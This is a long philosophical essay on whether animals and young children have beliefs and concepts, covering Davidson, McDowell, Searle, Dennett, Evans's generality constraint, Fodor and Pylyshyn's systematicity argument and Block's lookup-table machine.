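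Two lionesses cornering a gazelle complete most of the triangle. Each watches the other while both watch the gazelle, so each can notice when the other responds in an unusual way. Davidson considers this necessary for thought but insufficient, because the lionesses must also communicate in language before each can know that the other has the same gazelle in mind. (A fluent machine trained only on text would have the opposite problem, with plenty of language but no gazelle.)

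Roskies objects that nothing in the triangle seems to require speech rather than joint action, and that I can't use another person to discover that there is a world outside my mind unless I already take that person to be part of it. Ludwig, in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (2020), asks whether adding a second creature could help at all if a solitary one can't have thoughts with content.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection from Robert Lurz. To compare its beliefs with another's, an animal has to attribute beliefs to the other, but the attribution needn't be justified. People routinely attribute beliefs to dogs based on how the dogs behave. Even if Davidson is right that these attributions are unjustified, he hasn't shown that one animal couldn't make them about another. Some animals do keep track of what others can see. In an experiment by Brian Hare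 and colleagues, low-ranking chimpanzees went for food when a dominant animal couldn't see it. This is evidence that they understand seeing, but it doesn't show that they understand belief.

Davidson admits that he can't prove this step. In *Rational Animals* he says he doesn't know how to show that sharing a world with other speakers is the only way to get the contrast between belief and truth, but that he has no idea how else we could get it. In *Externalisms* he says that the difference between a learner's responses and a teacher's leaves room for the idea of error, but that we probably can't tell how the learner acquires that idea.

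Couto takes Davidson to be a sceptic about animal thought, who holds only that we could never confirm it. Davidson's arguments may support no more than this. But his *Rational Animals* goes further, stating as its thesis that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language".

### What the dog thinks about the oak

Davidson argues separately that we can't report an animal's beliefs in our words, using an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves, unseen by the dog, and runs up a maple. The dog paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

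That oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog also think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person could believe one of these things without the other, so they are different beliefs, but it is hard to see what the dog could do to show which it had. It may not even think of the oak as a tree. Davidson argues that to think of something as a tree, one needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn.

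Carruthers replies that a thought can be real even if nobody else can think it. Einstein may have had thoughts too sophisticated for anyone else to entertain, and they would still have been his. We might also be unable to think the dog's thought about the oak, because the dog's concepts are so unlike ours. But we could describe the thought from the outside, as with the ape and her termites, by saying that the dog believes, of that oak, that the cat went up it.

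Davidson objects that such a description still implies that the dog has some way of picking out the oak. Carruthers can agree, since the dog presumably picks it out by its look, smell or position, and experiments on which trees it confuses could narrow this down. Davidson himself says there is no fixed list of the general beliefs required, so it isn't obvious why a dog couldn't manage with a few about things that stand still and that cats run up. If he insisted on a full set, two people with different knowledge of trees would have trouble sharing a belief about a tree.

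Roskies also objects that even if beliefs and language both draw fine distinctions, it doesn't follow that only language can draw them. Jerry Fodor, for example, thought that believers need an inner language of thought but not one they can speak. Davidson himself claims only that these considerations suggest there probably can't be *much* thought without language, which is why he needs the argument from error.

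### Reasons that one can question

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues that experience can justify a belief only if the experience already involves concepts, because a bare impact from outside could cause a belief but not give us a reason for it. On his view, having these concepts requires being able to examine one's own reasons. Someone who sees a wet pavement and concludes that it has rained can ask whether the pavement is good evidence, and can change their mind on learning that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by. A dog that runs to the door when it sees its lead doesn't seem able to ask whether the lead is a good reason to expect a walk.

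Carruthers takes McDowell to mean that only creatures who appreciate the force of reasons have beliefs or act intentionally. But McDowell often claims less. In *Mind and World* he uses "conceptual" in a demanding sense, for abilities that one can exercise in thinking that is open to reflection on its own credentials. In a later essay, *Conceptual Capacities in Perception*, he describes rationality as responsiveness to reasons *as such*. He doesn't deny that an animal fleeing from danger is responding to something that is in fact a reason to flee, only that it responds to the danger *as* a reason. He also grants that animals perceive things and feel pain and fear.

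In this demanding sense, the requirement doesn't conflict with Carruthers's claim that the dog has beliefs. It becomes a condition on having a mind only if nothing less can count as acting on a belief, and McDowell would need a further argument for that. The rats that stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill sensibly combined two pieces of information. It would be odd to withhold the word "belief" solely because they couldn't ask whether they had been right to do so. Elisabeth Camp later drew a less demanding requirement, stimulus-independence, from this tradition.

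### Searle and consciousness

Searle's position concerns consciousness more than language. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argues that a mental state that represents something must be either conscious or, in principle, able to become conscious. He calls this the connection principle. On this view, someone who is asleep can still believe that Paris is in France, because the belief could become conscious.

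Searle's argument starts from the feature of belief that Davidson used to deny that the dog has beliefs. We always think of a thing under some aspect, so wanting water is different from wanting H₂O, though they are the same stuff. Searle argues that no facts about behaviour or nerve cells, described from outside, could make a state a desire for one rather than the other. When the desire is conscious, the difference lies in how things seem to whoever has it. When it is unconscious, he says, only a brain state exists, and it counts as a desire for water only because it can produce the conscious desire.

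A realist like Carruthers will look for the difference between wanting water and wanting H₂O in the structure of the desires. The desire for water might contain a part that connects it with rivers and thirst, while the desire for H₂O might contain parts for hydrogen and oxygen. If these parts are enough to distinguish the desires, consciousness isn't needed. It is also unclear which states could "in principle" become conscious, since no one knows what it would take to make an unconscious process in the visual system conscious.

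Searle credits animals with beliefs and desires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we can't resist doing so because animals' sense organs resemble ours and because we can't otherwise make sense of their behavior. But he says that without language, animals can't think about money, marriages, days of the week or events before they were born.

Carruthers holds that bees have beliefs but no consciousness. Searle would have to reject one half of this view, because he thinks that states that could never become conscious aren't beliefs. It is hard to see how he could find out whether bees lack beliefs or are conscious. Suppose we discovered the process in human brains that produces conscious belief, and bees had a similar but not identical one. Searle thinks behaviour is irrelevant unless similar physiological processes cause it, so we couldn't use the bee's flights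 to judge whether its process was similar enough.

### Dennett and talking to oneself

Dennett's claim about language differs from Davidson's, though the two are easy to confuse. Dennett counts a dog as a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, even though the dog has no language. But in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argues that only language gives a mind discrete, structured states that can follow one another in a train of thought.

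Dennett describes the brain as many specialised circuits working at the same time. He imagines an early human, used to asking others for help, who asked a question when nobody was there and found himself answering it. By speaking aloud and hearing himself, he passed information from one part of his brain to another part that needed it. With practice, the talk became silent. Dennett calls the resulting stream of inner words a Joycean machine, after the novelist James Joyce.

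This could explain why people rehearse plans in words, but it doesn't rule out other ways of combining separate pieces of information. If Carruthers is right about the bee, it combines one belief about nectar with different goals without language. Varley and Siegal (2000), in *Evidence for cognition without grammar*, reported that a patient with severe aphasia who could no longer use grammar could still work out causes and understand that other people had false beliefs. The case shows that such thinking can survive the loss of grammar, but the patient had already used language for years, so grammar may still be needed for such thinking to develop.

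### Three-year-olds

Three-year-olds are a good test case because they talk, and say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", but fail a well-known test of understanding belief. In Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where the chocolate is now. From about the age of four, children increasingly choose the cupboard where Maxi left it.

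Roskies uses this to pose a dilemma for Davidson. If having the concept of belief means being able to pass such a test, three-year-olds have beliefs without the concept. If the test is too hard and children understand false beliefs much earlier, they may have the concept before they have much language.

The evidence for the second possibility has weakened. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported a test that required no talking. Infants aged 15 months saw an actor put a toy in one of two boxes, and then saw the toy move to the other box when she wasn't looking. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Other researchers soon reported similar results with other measures.

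Several attempts to repeat these results then failed. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, gave two-year-olds four kinds of non-verbal test. The children's anticipatory glances and their behaviour in a game with an adult didn't reproduce the earlier findings. Their looking times and pupil dilation gave some sign that they noticed when an outcome didn't fit someone's belief, but this depended on the order in which they saw the outcomes. The results of the four tests weren't consistent with one another either.

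These failures don't help Davidson. They weaken the evidence that infants have the concept of belief, but they also make it more likely that three-year-olds really lack it, and three-year-olds obviously believe things. Davidson could reply that the Maxi task is too demanding, partly because the child has to resist pointing to the chocolate, and that a believer needs only a simple sense of having been wrong.

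Even that seems hard for many three-year-olds. In an experiment by Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988), children saw a sweet box, looked inside and found pencils. When the experimenter asked what they had thought was in the box before they opened it, many three-year-olds said pencils. The case is close to Davidson's own example of the coin, but these children don't report the contrast that he thinks surprise requires. He allows for borderline cases, and might count these children among them. But he also says that the difference between having any beliefs and having none is dramatic, and children don't seem to change that dramatically around the age of four.

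McDowell faces a similar difficulty only if his demanding sense of "conceptual" is also a condition on belief. A three-year-old can often answer "why?" but rarely wonders whether the answer is a good one. McDowell describes growing up as a gradual initiation into giving and assessing reasons, so he can say that the child is partly initiated. Three-year-olds pose no difficulty for Searle, since they are conscious. They pose none for Dennett either, because they talk to themselves as they play, and he can treat this as an early form of the Joycean machine, before the speech becomes silent.

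### Does reason change the whole mind?

Matthew Boyle defends the special status of reason without denying that dogs have minds. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), he argues against the idea that people have the same sort of perception and desire as other animals, plus an extra ability to reflect on them. Carruthers's account fits this description, since he holds that humans share a core belief-desire architecture with simpler creatures.

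Boyle argues that additive theories inherit two of Descartes's problems with mind and body. The first is explaining how the parts interact. If human perception is just animal perception, what it provides can move an animal to act but isn't yet a reason for anything. It might cause a person to judge that the pavement is wet, but Boyle thinks it remains mysterious how what the person sees could be their reason for judging this. The second is explaining what makes the perceiver and the thinker one subject, instead of an animal and a separate thinker overseeing it.

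Boyle takes his alternative from Aristotle. Plants and animals both feed, but when an animal hunts, perception and desire are part of how it feeds, not additions to the way a plant feeds. Similarly, he thinks, people and dogs both perceive and want things, but in people these abilities are themselves rational.

This also suggests an answer about three-year-olds. In *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012), Boyle treats rationality as belonging to the kind of animal that humans are, so a child can have a rational mind that is still developing. Davidson had allowed that we may call a week-old infant rational because of its species, but he said that it still differs from a normal adult in lacking beliefs and other such attitudes.

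A defender of the additive view can say that the problem of interaction disappears once perception yields structured beliefs. The same belief that the pavement is wet could make a person step carefully and serve as a premise when they wonder whether it has rained. Boyle would presumably say that a belief fit to serve as a premise is already a rational one. But then he needs to explain why the bee's belief about nectar, which also combines with other beliefs to guide its behavior, is different in kind rather than just usable for fewer things.

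Some of the human mind also seems unaffected by reason. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with reversed arrowheads, still look unequal after we have measured them. And in Dickinson's experiments, people and rats made the same mistake, under the same conditions, about whether their pressing caused an outcome. We would expect this if people have the same way of tracking causes as rats and can also reflect on it. Boyle can reply that two different kinds of ability may produce the same error, but he would then have to say how we should expect people to behave differently from rats if he is right.

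## The generality constraint

Anyone who can think that John is happy, and can also think about Harry, ought to be able to think that Harry is happy. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition on thought. It is less demanding than Davidson's, because a thinker could meet it without being able to talk, but it requires far more recombination than a bee needs to fly to a patch of flowers and back.

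According to Evans (1982), in *The Varieties of Reference*, someone who can think that a is F must also have the concepts needed to think that a is G, where G is any property they have an idea of. He called this the generality constraint. Evans died in 1980 before finishing the book, and McDowell edited it for publication. Evans was dissatisfied with his draft of the section on the constraint, so McDowell replaced much of it with material from Evans's lectures. We therefore shouldn't put too much weight on the exact wording.

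In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau point out that the wording needs two corrections in any case. First, it varies only the property, but elsewhere Evans varies the object too, so that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that b is F. Second, the things that recombine must be ways of thinking about objects and properties, rather than the objects and properties themselves. A person may know Venus both as the morning star and as the evening star without realising that they are one planet. That person has two ideas of one object, and each can combine with other ideas.

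### Two abilities at once

Evans bases the constraint on the idea that thoughts have structure. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability in both thoughts, the ability to think of something as happy. The thought that John is happy combines this ability with the ability to think of John, which is also used in thinking that John is sad. Evans pictures the thought that a is F as the point where two series of thoughts cross: a is F, b is F, c is F and so on, and a is F, a is G, a is H and so on.

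The warning lights on a car's dashboard lack this kind of structure. One light comes on when the oil is low and another when a door is open, but neither has a part that means "low", so the manufacturer has to fit another light to warn the driver that the coolant is low. If the thought that John is happy were like one of these lights, we couldn't tell from a person's ability to think it whether they could also think that Harry is happy.

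But a manufacturer could fit a light for every combination. Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, quotes a distinction by the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck that deals with this case. On a weak reading, the constraint requires only that a thinker's abilities follow a certain pattern, and a dashboard with all those lights follows it. On a strong reading, the pattern has to exist *because* the ability to think that a is F breaks down into an ability to think of a and an ability to think of a thing as F. Evans needs the strong reading, because the pattern is evidence for separate abilities but doesn't guarantee them.

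It is less obvious that having the separate abilities guarantees the pattern. Evans argues that it does, because knowing what it would be for John to be happy combines knowing which object John is with knowing what it is for an object to be happy. In *The Structure of Thoughts*, Lievers reconstructs Evans's view as holding that the most basic way to know which object is in question is to know what makes it different from everything else. For a material object, this means knowing what kind of thing it is and where it is at a given time. A thinker who knows this about John should also know what it would be for John to have any other property they understand.

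Lievers thinks this requirement is too strong. Someone who sees a movement in a hedge can think "that's brown" and "that's getting closer" before having any idea whether it is a bird or a rat. Attention has already singled the thing out. These thoughts have structure, and that structure can't come from knowledge the thinker doesn't yet have.

Christopher Peacocke's argument for the constraint avoids this difficulty. On his account, to have a concept is to know what it takes for something to be what the concept stands for. Someone who can think that John is happy knows what it takes to be John, knows what it takes to be happy, and understands what combining the two in a thought amounts to. If they also have a concept of Harry, they know what it takes to be Harry. Peacocke concludes that they then have all the knowledge they need to know what it would be for Harry to be happy.

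Lievers complains that this argument is too abstract and treats perception as an afterthought. It also has a gap, because it assumes that whatever lets the thinker combine John with happiness will work for Harry too. Suppose a mind kept what it knew about its family in one system and what it knew about its colleagues in another, and could think of people as happy in both. It might have every concept needed to think that its sister was happier than its boss, yet be unable to think it because its concepts of the two people were in separate systems. Peacocke could reply that such a mind would have two concepts, happy-at-home and happy-at-work, and no general concept of happiness. That may be a reasonable way to count concepts, but if every missing combination shows only that we have miscounted, no discovery could show that a thinker's concepts fail to recombine.

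### What Evans leaves open

Clapp and Duhau treat the constraint as a template that becomes a definite principle only once we specify what counts as being *able* to have a thought, what counts as *entertaining* one, and which recombinations the thinker must manage and how many. Each of these can be specified in ways that make the constraint easier or harder to satisfy.

| What has to be settled | An easy setting | A demanding setting |
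|---|---|---|
| Being able | The thinker has the underlying competence, even if memory or attention gets in the way | The thinker can have the thought when nothing present triggers it |
| Entertaining a thought | Recognising that the combination is well formed | Knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true |
| Which recombinations, and how many | Any one | Every grammatical one |

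Ordinary adults fail the constraint when all three are on the demanding setting, because they would have to know, without prompting, what would make each grammatical combination of their concepts true. Clapp and Duhau adapt an example from Searle. Most people have a fair idea of what it is for Obama to have passed the health care bill. "The health care bill passed Obama" is equally grammatical, but without any context we have no idea what would make it true.

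Duhau considers an even more extreme version that doesn't require the combinations of concepts to be grammatical. Someone who believes that Mary runs and wants to see kites in the sky would then have to be able to believe "Sky Mary kites run". No mind could meet that condition, because those words don't express anything that could be believed.

Almost anything satisfies the generality constraint when each of its requirements is set at its weakest. Duhau's weakest version requires only that each part of a state be able to combine with some other part in some other state. Perception seems to meet it, because someone who can see one patch of a wall as a certain shade of blue can presumably see another patch as the same shade. Clapp and Duhau also count a thought as a recombination of itself, for convenience. A thinker who needs only one recombination can then satisfy the constraint with the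 original thought alone.

The useful versions of the generality constraint are strict in one respect and lenient in another. One requires a thinker to be able to entertain every recombination of their concepts, but counts merely recognising that a thought is well formed as entertaining it. Another requires a full grasp of what would make a thought true, but only for a handful of recombinations. It is easy to use a lenient version by accident to show that people meet the constraint, and then draw a conclusion that follows only from a demanding one. Clapp and Duhau accuse Fodor of doing this when he argues from the systematicity of thought to its having meaningful parts.

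### Twelve thoughts

Suppose a thinker has ideas of three things (Caesar, Brutus and the number seven) and four predicates ("is bald", "is tired", "is brave" and "is prime"). These give 3 × 4 = 12 grammatical combinations. Five of them are category mistakes, Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as though it belonged to a different category.

| | is bald | is tired | is brave | is prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
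| **Caesar** | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary | category mistake |
| **Brutus** | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary | category mistake |
| **Seven** | category mistake | category mistake | category mistake | ordinary |

Suppose the thinker can think that Caesar is bald. Evans's sentence as printed varies only the property, so it requires the four thoughts in Caesar's row. Varying the object as well adds the thoughts that Brutus is bald and that seven is bald, which makes six. The constraint applies to these thoughts too. Since the thinker can think that Caesar is prime, they must be able to think that Brutus is prime and that seven is prime. Repeating this for the other properties fills the table, so the strong version requires all 12 thoughts.

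A version of the constraint that excludes category mistakes requires seven thoughts, six about the two men and one about the number. It also splits the table into separate parts for the men and the number, so being able to think that Caesar is bald no longer requires being able to think anything about seven. The thinker must be able to think that seven is prime only because we supposed that they had the concepts of seven and of being prime and could use them.

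Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, gives the weakest of the three versions. He distinguishes several forms of the constraint and dismisses some of them as ill-motivated. The form he keeps replaces "all" with "some". A thinker who can think that Caesar is bald must also be able to think something else about Caesar, such as that he is tired, and to think of something else, such as Brutus, that it is bald. Three thoughts are enough for this. Applying the rule to the two new thoughts requires a further thought about Brutus and a further thought about being tired. The thought that Brutus is tired meets both requirements, so four thoughts are enough in total.

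Carruthers's wording also differs from Evans's in that his strong version covers all the concepts a creature *could* possess, as well as those it has. The table would therefore have to include every name and predicate the creature might ever acquire. But he requires only that it be metaphysically possible for the creature to have each thought, which is about as lenient as a standard of ability can be.

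Under the weak version, a thinker could believe that Brutus and Mark Antony are brave, and have many opinions about Caesar, yet be unable even to consider whether Caesar is brave. Evans would presumably take this gap as a reason to doubt that the thinker has the concepts. Whether he would be right depends, I think, on what explains the gap. If the thinker's thoughts are separate states with no shared parts, like dashboard lights, and this one is simply missing, Evans would be right. But if the thinker has reusable concepts and keeps its concept of Caesar in a system that can't access its concept of bravery, the gap comes from how the systems are connected. The weak version allows the gap in both cases, so satisfying it doesn't show which kind of thinker we have.

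### Is "Caesar is prime" a thought?

Evans didn't intend to require all 12 thoughts, since he adds in a footnote that the predicates have to be of a category appropriate to the subjects. P. F. Strawson, whose account of subject and predicate Evans drew on, also restricted which predicates can go with which subjects. Peacocke builds a restriction into the constraint itself: someone who can think that a is F must be able to think that b is F if b is among the things of which F is true or false.

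Peacocke's restriction excludes "Caesar is prime" only if "prime" is neither true nor false of Caesar. If it is false of him, he is in the relevant range, and a thinker with both concepts must be able to think that he is prime. The disagreement is therefore about whether "Caesar is prime" is false or nonsense.

There is some reason to treat "Caesar is a prime number" as nonsense rather than as false. A person who says that Caesar had a full head of hair is wrong, but we can imagine what it would be like for them to be right. Nobody knows how to imagine Caesar being a prime number. Looking for evidence either way would be odd, and readers would be puzzled if a historian wrote that Caesar was not prime.

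Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that we should drop these restrictions. She points out that sentences which cross categories often play a substantial role in inference. If Caesar is prime, for example, then he isn't the product of two smaller whole numbers, and at least one prime thing crossed the Rubicon. People also rely on such inferences to understand metaphors. To understand Macbeth's line "Life's but a walking shadow", a listener has to work out what would follow if life were a shadow, perhaps that it has no substance and is soon gone. Camp sees no good reason to deny that sentences we can reason with in this way have conditions under which they would be true. She concludes that competent thinkers can grasp such thoughts and ought to be able to.

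A sentence can have consequences without anyone understanding it. "Caesar is a slithy tove" implies that something is a slithy tove, even if nobody knows what that means. But Camp's cases are better, because their inferences draw on what we know about primes, people and shadows. Her point about metaphor also seems stronger for Macbeth's line than for "Caesar is prime", which has little use, although one could say it of a man whose loyalties can't be divided.

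The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* sorts explanations of what is wrong with such sentences by whether they locate the problem in syntax, meaning or the circumstances of use. If the problem is in the circumstances of use, "Caesar is prime" can be meaningful and still be a silly thing to say. This fits how people react. If a teacher asked a child who had just learned about prime numbers whether Caesar was one, the child might well say "Of course not, he's a person!" That is a good answer, and it would be hard to explain if the question had no meaning. So I think Camp is probably right about people.

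It would still be unreasonable to require thoughts that cross categories of a creature that doesn't talk. Such thoughts are rarely useful for finding food or avoiding enemies, and people may be able to have them only because words are so easy to put together. But once we allow exceptions, someone defending the view that an animal has thoughts can explain away any missing combination by calling it a category mistake for that animal. Clapp and Duhau raise this problem for Fodor, who would need to say what a category mistake is without relying on the recombination he is trying to establish. Anyone who uses the constraint to test animals also needs an account of category mistakes that doesn't assume recombination.

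Clapp and Duhau argue that a combination is grammatical only relative to a particular system of representation. If a creature has two systems with different grammars, a mixture of parts from both isn't grammatical in either, so the creature's inability to think it doesn't violate the generality constraint. This is a fair reading of the constraint, but it would allow a mind made of 20 sealed systems to satisfy it as easily as a mind with one, so long as parts recombined within each system. Presumably people hoped the constraint would exclude this kind of isolation.

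### Do people pass?

Even with category mistakes set aside, people may not meet the strong version. Clapp and Duhau report Charles Travis's objection that normal people entertain few thoughts if doing so requires grasping what would make every relevant recombination true. For example, someone may know what it is for a wall to be blue, and be able to think about ink, without knowing whether ink that looks black in the bottle and dries blue on the page counts as blue ink, because what they learned about walls doesn't settle the question.

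A defender of Evans can say that this person knows well enough what it would be for ink to be blue, and just hasn't decided about an awkward case. That seems right, but it requires only a partial grasp of what would make the thought true, and the defender then has to say how partial that grasp can be. If it is enough to know that the thought is the kind of thing that could be true, "the health care bill passed Obama" may again count as a thought that people can have.

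Just after stating the constraint, Evans himself concedes that it may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms", but he doesn't explain why. Clapp and Duhau suggest reading him as allowing that someone can really think that a is F even if they can manage only some of the relevant recombinations. We would then need to know how many recombinations are enough.

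In 2010, Imogen Dickie proposed a version of the generality constraint between "every" and "some". She considers the claim that someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a has other properties, within some *reasonable range*, and that other objects, within some reasonable range, are F. She objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and gives a new argument for a weaker one.

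A reasonable range is vague, but probably in a helpful way. Suppose someone could think that a certain dog was barking, but not that it was asleep, hungry, wet or nearby. We would wonder whether they were thinking about a dog at all, or only noticing some barking. We wouldn't wonder this if the only thought they lacked was that the dog was a sound investment, although that thought isn't a category mistake. One way to draw the line would be to ask which thoughts a thinker needs to keep track of the dog when it changes, since a dog can stop barking and still be there. The range would then depend on the kind of object, and a thinker could be much better at recombining thoughts about dogs than thoughts about numbers.

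### A rule for theories or a test for creatures

Evans offered the constraint as a rule for people who construct theories of thought. As Duhau explains it, we shouldn't credit someone with the thought that a is F unless we are prepared to credit them with the whole range of related thoughts. Evans took this to be part of what it is to be a thought, so he didn't need an experiment to find out whether thoughts obey it. Suppose a toddler says "Daddy gone" whenever her father leaves, but shows no sign that she could think the same of her mother or the milk. A theorist who follows Evans will look for a simpler description, perhaps that the sound of the front door triggers the words, rather than conclude that toddlers have thoughts that violate the constraint.

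Others have since used the constraint as a test for having a mind. Carruthers describes a view on which having a mind requires thought, thought requires concepts, and a creature with the concepts F, G, a and b must be able to think every combination of them. Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues in *Do honeybees have concepts?* that honeybees fail the constraint, while Carruthers thinks that invertebrates satisfy every well-motivated version of it.

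Both uses rely on the same conditional, that whoever has concepts can recombine them, but they differ in what we know beforehand. We are already sure that people have concepts, so we would have reason to reject a theory on which human concepts couldn't recombine. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) uses the constraint in this way against theories that divide the whole human mind into specialised modules, including one by Carruthers himself. If people turned out to recombine their concepts less freely than Evans supposed, we would weaken the constraint rather than conclude that people have no concepts.

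We have no such assurance about bees or chimpanzees. If one of them lacks a combination, we can conclude either that it has no concepts or that the constraint is too strong, but we can't tell which from the missing combination. The most obvious safeguard is to fix the three settings before testing and check that ordinary people would pass. The strong version is a poor entry test by that standard, since it would exclude animals for falling short of an ideal that Evans thought people might only approximate.

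Philosophers have also used the constraint to distinguish kinds of state within a single mind. Heck suggests that beliefs satisfy it and perceptions don't. Heck's example, offered only as a possibility, is that vision explicitly registers two points as being the same colour only when they lie on one small connected surface, whereas a person can believe that any two things they can think of are the same colour. Duhau replies that it is hard to find a version of the constraint that separates belief from perception, because perception satisfies the weakest version and belief fails the strongest. Several versions in between assume a subject-predicate structure that comes from thought, so perception fails them by definition.

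A more promising case comes from Jacob Beck (2012), who argues from experimental work in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* that analogue magnitude states, which we use to estimate quantities without counting, don't recombine as the constraint requires. At a glance, most people can see that 10 dots are fewer than 20, or that 19 are fewer than 38, but not that 19 are fewer than 20. If these judgements consisted of recombinable parts, one for each quantity and one for "fewer than", someone who could make the first two should be able to make the third. People can still count the dots and then think that 19 is less than 20, so the failure doesn't show that they lack concepts. An animal could likewise fail the constraint in its sense of quantity but pass in its memory for places, so anyone who tests it has to specify which states they are testing.

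## Beliefs built from parts: compositional structure

Knowing whether a thinker's thoughts recombine doesn't settle whether its beliefs have parts, because recombination concerns what the thinker can do, while parts concern the states inside it. A railway station, for example, could store a complete recording of every announcement it might need, or it could splice each announcement together from recordings of towns, times and platform numbers. Passengers might never notice the difference. But at the station that splices, damage to the recording of "Leeds" would spoil every announcement about Leeds, while at the other station damage to one recording would spoil only one announcement.

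A belief has compositional structure if, like the spliced announcement, it has parts whose meanings and arrangement fix the meaning of the whole. Realists such as Carruthers also require the parts to have causal powers, as the recording of "Leeds" does. Evans's principle specifies which thoughts a thinker must be able to have, and it takes a further argument to show that those thoughts have parts with causal powers. The best-known such argument is Fodor and Pylyshyn's, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

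### From abilities to parts

They argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another through connections of varying strength. Connectionists agreed that people have inner representations, so the dispute was about whether those representations have parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network with a node for "A and B" and another node for "A", wired so that activity in the first excites the second. The first node's label contains the letter A, but the node itself has no part that means A, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. The other machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever it has written something of the form "P and Q", it writes P. This rule works because the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and it also works for "C and D"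 without new wiring.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call machines of the tape-writing kind Classical, and they argue that the human mind is Classical:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and human thought is like this in general.
2. This systematicity is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, systematicity is what we should expect.
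4. If thoughts have no parts, there is no reason why the ability to have one should bring the ability to have the other.
5. The best explanation of systematicity is therefore that thoughts have parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorized a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, which never happens with native speakers. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then people who understand both sentences can have both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals without language. They think an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger, though they call this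 an empirical question on which they are prepared to bet.

The third premise requires parts of the right kind. Suppose that the thought that John loves the girl consists of three features: John-as-lover, loves, and the-girl-as-loved. A mind could have all three and still be unable to think that the girl loves John, because it lacked John-as-loved, a separate feature no more connected to John-as-lover than to the feature of having a handle. The same part has to serve in both positions and mean roughly the same thing in each, which is why knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

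The fact that a thought about John, a girl and love is about several things doesn't show that it has parts, since a single dashboard light could mean that the oil is low and a door is open. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that both sides can agree that the content of a thought is complex while disagreeing about whether the inner state that carries it is. *Explainability Through Systematicity* makes a related distinction between the systematicity of thinking, which concerns the thoughts people can have, and the systematicity of what they think, which concerns the structure of the contents. Only the systematicity of thinking is something Fodor and Pylyshyn can use inner parts to explain.

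Fodor later described the step from systematicity to the claim that beliefs have parts as an argument to the best explanation, in a remark that Clapp and Duhau quote. The claim could therefore be false even if all the evidence for systematicity is sound, if something else explains systematicity equally well.

### A list of four thoughts

The simplest alternative to compositional structure is a list. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R means "admires", these cover each of two people admiring themselves and each admiring the other. A mind could store the four sentences as unanalysed items and still behave perfectly systematically. For such a small language, this is probably the most efficient method.

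But suppose every mind in the group has exactly these four sentences. A list doesn't explain why, because it could just as easily contain only three of them, or a sentence about the weather in place of one. Two names, one relation and a rule that either name can go on either side of the relation produce these four sentences and no others.

A list also grows quickly. With 100 names and 20 relations, there are 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 thoughts of this form, and a list needs an entry for each. A mind that builds its thoughts from parts needs only 120 parts and a rule for combining them. To think about one more person, it adds one part, while the list needs another 4,020 entries, since 101 × 20 × 101 = 204,020.

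A person who has just met someone called Priya can at once wonder whether she admires John, fears him or is taller than he is. That person could not have acquired thousands of thoughts about Priya in advance, through evolution or experience. This ability therefore helps Fodor and Pylyshyn more than the fact that people can think both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John. Someone might explain that pair by saying that we grow up hearing about love in both directions and store both thoughts.

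But having parts does not strictly guarantee systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a Classical system could be built with gaps, for example by adding a rule that a certain name may appear only on the left of a relation. They argue that such a rule is more complicated than one without the restriction and would need special justification, so a Classical system is systematic by default.

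### A machine that talks from a table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a far longer list in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every possible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it.

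The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it would exhibit only its programmers' intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Realists about belief will agree, and would say the same about the program that looks up its answers about bees. Dennett's view, however, seems to count both the machine and the program as believers.

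But nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 1,000<sup>27</sup>, or 10<sup>81</sup>, possible sequences after 27 turns, more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms commonly estimated to be in the observable universe. So a real device that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever we raise isn't looking up whole conversations. Block's example means that good conversation can't guarantee any particular inner structure, but it does little to weaken conversation as evidence that a real device uses some more efficient method.

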